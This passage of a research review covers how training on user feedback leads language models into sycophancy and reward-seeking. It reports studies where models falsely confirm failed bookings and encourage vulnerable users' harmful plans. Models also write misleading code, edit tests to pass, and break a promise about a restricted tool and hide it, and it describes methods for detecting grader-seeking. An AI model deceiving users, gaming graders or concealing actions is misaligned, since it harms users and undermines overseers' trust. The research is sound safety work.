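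Refreshing did not prevent over-optimisation. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. In a live test, active users engaged 2.9% less with the twelfth version than with the previous one. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This is better evidence than Gao and colleagues' experiment that high scores can mislead when real people use a model, although engagement is not the same as approval.

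Each round of reinforcement learning scored only one reply to a fixed conversation, so it did not directly reward making a user come back the next day. But Meta also tested each new version on real users for a week, and engagement over that week was its main measure of success. Conversations with the released version then supplied data for the next one. A model behavior that brought people back could therefore carry over from one version to the next even if no reward model detected it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent may include the product team, since the whole process would have produced different models if users had responded differently.

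### Rewards from users' own reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions, but kept it fixed while the policy trained. It predicted users' reactions well for models that had not been trained on it. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

Optimising the score produced more hearts but made the chatbot worse in other ways. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the larger weight on hearts. In the version with the smaller weight, hearts increased by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. Both versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

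The more heavily optimised version also said goodbye too often. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.7% without the heart score, and it answered one user's gibberish with a series of farewells. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart, because users often give hearts as a conversation ends. The farewell was mostly a sign that a pleasant chat was over, not the reason for the heart, but the reward model could not distinguish the two, so the chatbot learned a feature of text that only accompanied satisfaction. The cheerful tone, by contrast, probably did please people and help to earn the extra hearts.

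Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, decided that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the final answer that followed. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The team used the models, which predicted whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, only to help select good replies for later versions to imitate.

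On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Four days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

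For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from thumbs gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward counts half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 1.1 to 1.05. If another change then adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score, the flattering answer scores higher overall, 1.15 to 1.1, although it would still score lower on the main reward alone, 0.7 to 1.0.

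OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or report separate tests of each change. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than people sometimes suggest. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, still considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because we do not understand all the ways it can go wrong.

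Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of their response, and later called that decision wrong. Even if the reward had not included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, this step would have favoured a model that users enjoyed.

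Both companies trained their models in rounds, so a user's reaction could affect only a later version. If users responded well to flattery from one version, training on their reactions could make the next version flatter users too.

### Automated graders and checkable answers

OpenAI says its rewards are meant to assess whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Only the last is directly about users' reactions. OpenAI did not disclose how much each counts or which it grades automatically. Nie and colleagues mention one simple automated reward, a penalty for very long replies, which they introduced because the model sometimes repeated itself endlessly. The penalty and changes to other training stages together reduced such loops by 57.8%. They also contrast social chat with work that has checkable answers,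 which have made reinforcement learning effective for models such as China's DeepSeek-R1.

Kenton and colleagues' test helps distinguish these methods. If people came to prefer confident wrong answers, a program that checks whether 17 × 24 is 408 would still give the same marks, so training on those marks would not change. A language model that grades answers for helpfulness has learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, so it may have picked up people's bias toward a confident tone. If so, its grades are another form of stored feedback, even though no person reads the answers.

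A check can also be an incomplete measure of success, since code can pass its tests with hard-coded answers. Many requests have no automated check. For example, no program can confirm that an explanation of why dough has to rest was clear to the person who asked.

The failed booking is a more promising case, because a program could look for a valid ticket in the airline's records. The false confirmation would then score 0 even if it pleased the user, and the assistant would gain nothing by talking the user out of the trip. But an honest admission of failure would also score 0, because there would still be no ticket. To reward honesty over the lie, developers would need a second check that compares what the assistant told the user with the airline's records.

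## What assistants learn when users' ratings are the reward

If no program checks the airline's records, an assistant that falsely reports success can get a better rating than one that admits it failed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to make such false reports in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used ratings from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that almost always behaved safely at the start. The result is early and the model is weak by current standards, but the experiment is unusually relevant to assistants trained on satisfaction because the ratings came from the same simulated users the assistant was talking to.

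### Training on simulated ratings

Each round of training began with new conversations between the current model and simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. To get a finer score, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the second model assigned to it. A reply with a 50% chance of an 8, a 30% chance of a 6 and a 20% chance of a 3 would score 6.4. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make replies from the first group more likely and those from the second less likely. The next round started with the updated model.

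The researchers used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft, and wants support for it | Encourage the user |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if the error had not happened |
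| Advice on risky acts | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model's replies varied at random, as language models' replies normally do, and training reinforced the ones that earned good ratings, so the model learned to lie and flatter without being shown how. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted reassurance about taking medication from work to sell, and the trained model praised the plan. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

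The booking results are evidence that the model pursued neither the outcome the user wanted nor the user's satisfaction on the day of the trip. The tool always failed, so the assistant could not get anyone a ticket, but a model pursuing either target would have mentioned the error so that the user could book elsewhere. The results can't distinguish between the user's immediate satisfaction, the user's approval, the recorded rating and the score as targets, because a single number represented all four in this experiment.

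A single text feature, such as a confident confirmation, also poorly explains the behavior, because the model learned three ways of avoiding the bad news and only one involves confirming anything. The model trained only on advice about risky acts also lied about bookings, so what it learned was not specific to smoking or gambling. It may have learned to avoid disappointing people, or it may have learned a broad habit of leaving out unwelcome facts, which would produce the same replies without any objective about the user.

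### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem probably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two types of user. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to encouragement, and the others preferred sound advice. Notes in each conversation, like those in an assistant's memory, described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as able to make their own decisions.

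Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The following invented ratings show why a small minority can matter:

| Reply | Rating from a vulnerable user | Rating from another user |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 9 | 2 |
| Sound advice | 4 | 7 |

If the model gives everyone sound advice, its average rating is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.94, compared with only 2.14 if it encourages everyone. Encouraging vulnerable users and advising the rest raises the average to 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04. The gain is small, but no policy that treats all users alike can match it. The training method could also increase vulnerable users' influence. Only about 6% of conversations counted as thumbs-up, so if vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

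Targeting only pays if the model can tell the two types apart. Let p be the probability that the current user is vulnerable. With the ratings above, encouragement earns more on average if

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 7(1 − p)

which means that p must be above one half. When 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds before the model has read anything are 1 to 49. A cue must therefore be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others before it makes targeting worthwhile. The simulation easily met this condition, because the researchers had a language model write the telltale traits into the notes. Real users' histories are less tidy, although an assistant that remembers months of conversation may have a great deal of evidence about them.

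In further experiments, half of the users were vulnerable, and the cues for identifying them varied. Without the notes, the model could still identify vulnerable users when their opening messages gave fairly clear signs of vulnerability. When those messages were ambiguous, it had difficulty in conversations with one exchange but not in those with two. In another version, both types of user sent identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with others.

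The most informative version used a favourite colour instead of gullibility to mark vulnerable users. Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, so it tried encouragement less often.

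In these results, the same model wrote encouraging replies to some users and cautionary ones to others, so it wasn't pursuing a fixed text feature regardless of the user. But the results don't show that it pursued anyone's satisfaction. A liking for red doesn't indicate whether someone wants to hear that gambling is fine, so the model could exploit this cue without understanding the user's psychology. The rule "if the notes mention red, encourage" would earn the full reward. The model must have represented whatever distinguished the two types of user, but not necessarily what either type felt.

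### Distorted reasoning

The researchers also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. In most cases it justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. One user, a restaurant owner, had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was struggling to stay awake at work. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it had to validate the owner's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy, and it planned not to mention the drug's harms. When the researchers changed only the owner's character traits to those of a less vulnerable user, the model advised against taking the drug.

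Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. The plan to keep the owner coming back may not show that the model had an objective about a person's future behaviour, even though the plan states one. Openly self-serving reasons of this kind were rare, and the instructions pressed the model to keep explaining its motives until it reached their "root", which would encourage it to supply a motive whether or not it had one. Other research has found that models' written reasoning can differ from what determines their answers. A model that had simply learned to encourage certain users might then produce a plausible justification, as people sometimes do when asked to explain a habit.

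The trained model's harmful advice depended on the traits in the user's notes. The model had not come to treat drug use as acceptable in general, and when the researchers asked whether recommending drugs was ever excusable, it said no. A general question about drugs would therefore not have revealed the harmful advice.

### Safeguards that backfired

One safeguard was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. When only 2% of users in training had been vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all.

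The other safeguard used a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. Instead, the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the booking error, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

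Selection alone can explain the change, without assuming that the assistant wanted good ratings and looked for another way to get them. Once the filter had removed the lies, the remaining highly rated conversations included some in which the assistant had happened to discourage the user, and training made such replies more common. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a training process from the frozen policy it produces. Here, the process kept selecting replies that earned high ratings, but the resulting policy need not have had ratings as its target.

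### What simulated users can show

The users were simulated, so the assistant had no real people to influence. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and was also the model the assistant had started from. The assistant may therefore have learned what this particular model rates highly, including preferences that no person has. We can't infer from the experiment how often a model trained on real thumbs-up data would lie or target vulnerable people.

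The researchers also built in some of the conditions that rewarded harm. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk always had a good experience afterwards, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but reply that the ratings only have to be realistic for a small minority, since the model learned to exploit 2% of users. This is a good reply for therapy talk, where some people probably do reward validation that harms them. For bookings, the hidden error matters more than the users' personalities, and real users couldn't see it either.

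The simulation shows that a model can start out safe and learn to deceive from ratings alone, without examples to imitate. An equivalent experiment on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to defend ethically. The researchers point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases are consistent with the results but don't establish that the training was responsible.

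The experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm was not significantly greater than in conversations of one or two exchanges. That result may only reflect a weak training method. The simulated recommender that polarised its users had a much simpler task.

### Wrong answers that people accept

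*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which training made models' answers harder for real people to judge correctly. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks and asked people to check the answers before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

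In the reading task, the reward came from one of two fixed reward models. One predicted how people would judge this kind of argument. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. Programming had too little human data to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

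Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork checked the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience checked the programs, with ten minutes for each. They could run the code and earned more for correct judgements. Their accuracy fell sharply after the models had been trained:

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Incorrect answers that people accepted |
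|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The increases in the last column are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. They cover only questions the model answered incorrectly both before and after training, so they do not come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

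People used the full three minutes on both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not simply putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people much less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the effect, not reinforcement learning in general.

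Before training, the models' weak arguments often contradicted themselves. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence, such as statistics. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The corresponding program from before training passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

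These results show that training had not taught the models to pursue correct answers, but they provide little evidence that it had taught them to pursue approval. In the programming task, the reward didn't include any human judgement, even a predicted one. The model learned to write programs that pass two simple tests, and people who relied on simple tests accepted more of its mistakes. An assistant can therefore become better at misleading people without having any objective about what they believe. In the reading task, the models may have been pursuing approval, the reward model's score, or the features of a persuasive argument.

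Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model Wen and colleagues studied, the probe did little better than guessing. That model may not have represented its programs as deceptive, or it may have done so in a way the probe could not detect.

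The experiment used small models and strict time limits. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), so people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds. In nine experiments conducted at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side. The model could change both what people believed and what they did. The manipulative techniques a model has learned are therefore weak evidence of how much it influences people, and even weaker evidence of whether it aims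 to.

### Eleven models compared with human advisers

Neither of these training experiments measured the assistants that most people use. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with human advisers. It measured how often the models and the humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only responses that clearly took a position.

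On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models' average rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The next test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these users were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful or dishonest actions.

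The paper reports that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but the 49 is a difference in percentage points, probably the average of 48, 51 and 47. On the advice questions, people endorsed users 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time, so the models did so more than twice as often.

These rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear position. An earlier version with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts. If we include every reply to the advice questions, human advisers explicitly endorsed the user in 12% of cases and GPT-5 in 39%. By this measure, the two least agreeable models, from Mistral and Qwen, endorsed users slightly less often than people did. Most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but the headline figure exaggerates how often an assistant openly takes the user's side.

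Who should count as a normal human adviser is also debatable. After Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this point in a letter to *Science*, Cheng and colleagues conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point". Strangers on Reddit have no stake in a quarrel, while a close friend might be gentler or worry more about the consequences. The result did not change when the researchers compared the models with paid online workers instead.

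The models differed most on harmful actions. Cheng and colleagues found that Claude endorsed 29% of them, Gemini 25% and DeepSeek 71%. Gemini still endorsed about 80% of users on the ordinary advice questions. If these models had pursued only the user's satisfaction, we would expect them to endorse harmful plans about as readily as ordinary ones, at least when users wanted endorsement. So something else also shapes their answers, probably including safety training.

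The wording of the replies also makes it unlikely that the models had learned only a few stock compliments. According to a news report from Stanford (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral-sounding, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and a model described this as unconventional but apparently motivated by a wish to understand the relationship. Either a general habit of finding a favourable interpretation or an objective of pleasing the user would explain such replies.

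### Why people reward agreement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

On a seven-point scale of how far they were in the right, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated their chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted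 fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

People did not seem to recognise the agreement as flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical chatbot. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its reply changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Distrust of AI therefore may not stop raters from giving sycophantic answers good ratings.

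An important weakness of the comparison is that it had no neutral chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so some of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse rather than from the agreeable one flattering them. They left out a neutral version partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

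The experiments also did not vary how a model was trained. Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, describes the findings as a causal link between alignment strategies and people's behaviour, but both chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. The experiments show that agreeable replies affect people and get better ratings, and there is evidence that training reinforces well-rated replies, so training on users' ratings probably increases sycophancy. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is consistent with this explanation. This evidence does not establish what objective a sycophantic model is pursuing.

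The agreeable chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". This set its verdict in advance, but it was not instructed to make anyone feel good. Following the rule was still enough to make people trust it, rate it more highly and want to return, as one would expect if it had pursued their satisfaction.

### Learned habits and aims about a mind

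Training can produce the same correspondence. Let c be what an assistant knows about the user, y its reply and s the user's satisfaction. An assistant that aims at satisfaction chooses

y*(c) = the reply y with the highest E[ s | y, c ]

An assistant with learned habits has only a rule that assigns a reply to each user and request. Training on satisfaction adjusts that rule until, for the kinds of users and requests that appeared in training, its replies are close to the ones that would satisfy users most. In those cases, it behaves like an assistant that pursues user satisfaction as a goal.

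Targeting is consistent with both an assistant that aims at satisfaction and one that has learned habits. The first uses the user's type to help predict how the user will feel, while the second uses it only to select which habit to apply. Even a detailed representation of the user's feelings would not settle which kind of assistant it is, because an assistant can use such information for other purposes. A tutor has to notice when a pupil is confused to explain fractions well, but the tutor's objective may still be that the pupil learns fractions.

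The two assistants can behave differently when a reply that usually satisfies users would not. Suppose a user likes red and matches the vulnerable users from training in every other way, but mentions that encouragement from chatbots makes them angry. An assistant that aims at satisfaction would stop encouraging this user, while one that had only learned to encourage people who like red would continue. But if some users in training had also complained about encouragement, the second assistant could have learned a different habit for them, and the test would no longer distinguish the two assistants. Experiments that change what a model believes about the person or program judging it can create conflicts that training did not cover.

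It may make little difference to the user whether an assistant gives a false confirmation out of habit or because it aims to satisfy them. The distinction matters more when judging whether the assistant's objective stays within its task. An assistant acting out of habit will probably keep using familiar phrases even after they stop pleasing anyone. An assistant that aims at the user's satisfaction has reason to try something new, using whatever tools it has.

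## Testing whether a model aims at its grader's approval

An assistant that tells a user a failed booking succeeded will write the same words whether it does so out of habit or to please the user. Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. If users want working programs and the grader rewards them, a coding assistant will write working programs whether it aims to help its users or to satisfy its grader, so inspecting more programs won't reveal which aim it has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares such cases to a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from rather than signs of the disease.

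More varied training may not correct a model that aims at reward. In CoinRun, levels with the coin in unusual places corrected the agent because it lost reward when it ran past the coin. But a model that aims at reward scores as well as one with the intended objective if it correctly predicts what the grader wants in each new case, so the rewards cannot favour either one.

The two models would behave differently if the grader wanted something that users did not. Kenton and colleagues look for agents by asking whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. Researchers can run a similar test here by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

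### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Here, a model "believes" something if it answers questions and acts as though it were true. They also count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader.

A model's written reasoning is sometimes enough to show that it is aiming at its grader's approval. A summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the same message mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and newer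 models may reveal less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, which would be the easiest way to change a model's beliefs about it, the models often ignored the statement unless the prompt also told them to consider it. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test. One model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so it appeared loyal to them while seeking reward.

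Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs through further training on thousands of documents, which a language model wrote as if a certain claim were true. One such claim was that OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, which build lists in the programming language Python more compactly than the usual alternative, a for-loop. The other claims concerned single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. These are matters of style with no correct answer, so a model that changes its style after reading the documents is probably responding to someone's preference.

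Each claim had about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. They described what a party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, because the model could simply have imitated such examples. Besides the grader, there were three parties whose preferences the documents could describe:

- the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding assistants
- OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer of the model
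- European Union law, in the form of an invented regulation that should matter little to a model writing code

In early trials, the researchers tried teaching models about one party's preference at a time, which failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want them too, and started using them. Similarly, a model that only wanted to help its users might learn that the grader likes comprehensions and assume that users do as well. The final method prevents this inference by giving the grader and another party opposite preferences.

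### The grader gap

The researchers train two copies of the same model. The first copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature f while the other party D prefers the alternative, ¬f. The second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often f appears in their work:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour, and it would be negative if the model sided with the other party.

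A feature that already appears in 98% of programs can hardly become more common, so the researchers often report the gap in log-odds, which turns a rate p into ln(p / (1 − p)). This also makes it easier to see what the gap measures. As a simplification, suppose that a model's starting habit gives f a log-odds of b, that the grader's preference shifts this by g, and that the other party's preference shifts it by d. The first copy then has log-odds of b + g − d and the second has b − g + d. The difference is

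2(g − d)

The starting habit cancels out, so it doesn't matter if the model already tended to use comprehensions. However, the gap only compares the two parties' influence. A gap of zero may mean that the model ignores both or follows both equally, and a model with a positive gap may still be influenced a good deal by its users.

### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, the researchers first applied it to three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. To make each version, they gave the original model tasks in which the three parties wanted different things, told it which party to serve, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and trained on the result. When asked directly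 which party they optimised for, the three versions named the correct one in 99%, 82% and 94% of answers respectively.

On a test of short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed. On the other three tests, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users, though less than the original model did. Højmark and colleagues think the problem is with this version and not the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, but the user-pleasing version is also the one most like an assistant trained on satisfaction.

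A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and another company's open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded any program that passed its tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, their average grader gaps against the three other parties rose as follows:

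| Model | Gap before training to cheat | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the larger increase. Practice at cheating apparently made both models more responsive to whatever they believed the grader wanted. A narrow habit of cheating would not explain these results, because the documents never mentioned editing tests.

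### Results from o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different points during a long run of reinforcement learning. This run was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover six pairs of parties, three style choices, and two opposite sets of documents for each combination of pair and style. They compared the copies' code on 14 tests.

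On average, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew over the run. For each, the estimated probability of an increase between the first and last checkpoints was practically 100%. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the model was probably not just becoming more responsive to anyone's preferences. Results varied by test. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

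Quotation marks matter little to anyone, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The model then received a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition:

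| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

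The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded completion as it had before reading any of the documents. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise in about nine runs out of ten and left the task unfinished, although the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted it finished. This comes close to one part of Turner's test for reward optimisation, which is whether a model would choose a higher score over a completed task. A good result on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model expected the test to reward honesty.

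In one transcript that the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint's reasoning included both that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. The model favored the grader's preference over the leadership's: it promised not to use the editing tool, used it anyway and did not tell the user.

### Doubts about the increase

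That transcript is not typical. In the style experiments, the checkpoints' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned what users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law preferred. It sometimes mentioned the grader's preference, and the late checkpoint did this more often than the early one. If a model's reasoning includes only the grader's preference, the model isn't choosing the grader over anyone else. It might even be treating the grader's preference as the users' preference too, a mistake that the opposing preferences should prevent.

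Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the increase. When they counted only outputs whose reasoning correctly recalled a party's preference, the average gap still grew, with at least 99.7% probability for each comparison with the grader. But this left very little data, with at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs qualifying on the ten tests they had added for o3. Thinking of the grader unprompted may also be part of reward-seeking, in which case removing its effect would understate the increase.

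The researchers' other measurements did not show the same increase. When the preferences were stated in the prompt, the gaps did not grow from the early to the late checkpoint, and on many comparisons they shrank. Tests meant to reveal reward-seeking also showed little sign of growth. The two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The researchers argue that prompts are unreliable because models recognise them as tests, and because the late checkpoint is generally worse at following instructions in prompts. They also count the prompt method's failure to show the increase they expected as evidence against the method, which is somewhat circular. The prompt method had passed its own check with models instructed to favour one party. I would not dismiss the increase, since the results with Redwood's models support the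 document method, but the evidence for the increase comes mainly from the document method.

 The experiment also covers a single training run of one model family, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that other set-ups could give different results.

Alternatively, the models may have seen through the documents. The researchers searched about 80,000 outputs for signs of this and found only one in which a model considered that the information might be a distraction. The search could not detect doubts that a model did not write down.

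### Grader awareness in system cards

Companies have looked for related signs in their own models and reported them in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of the same underlying model. It covers grader awareness, a model's representation of the fact that something will grade its work. The version Anthropic measured differed somewhat from the one it released.

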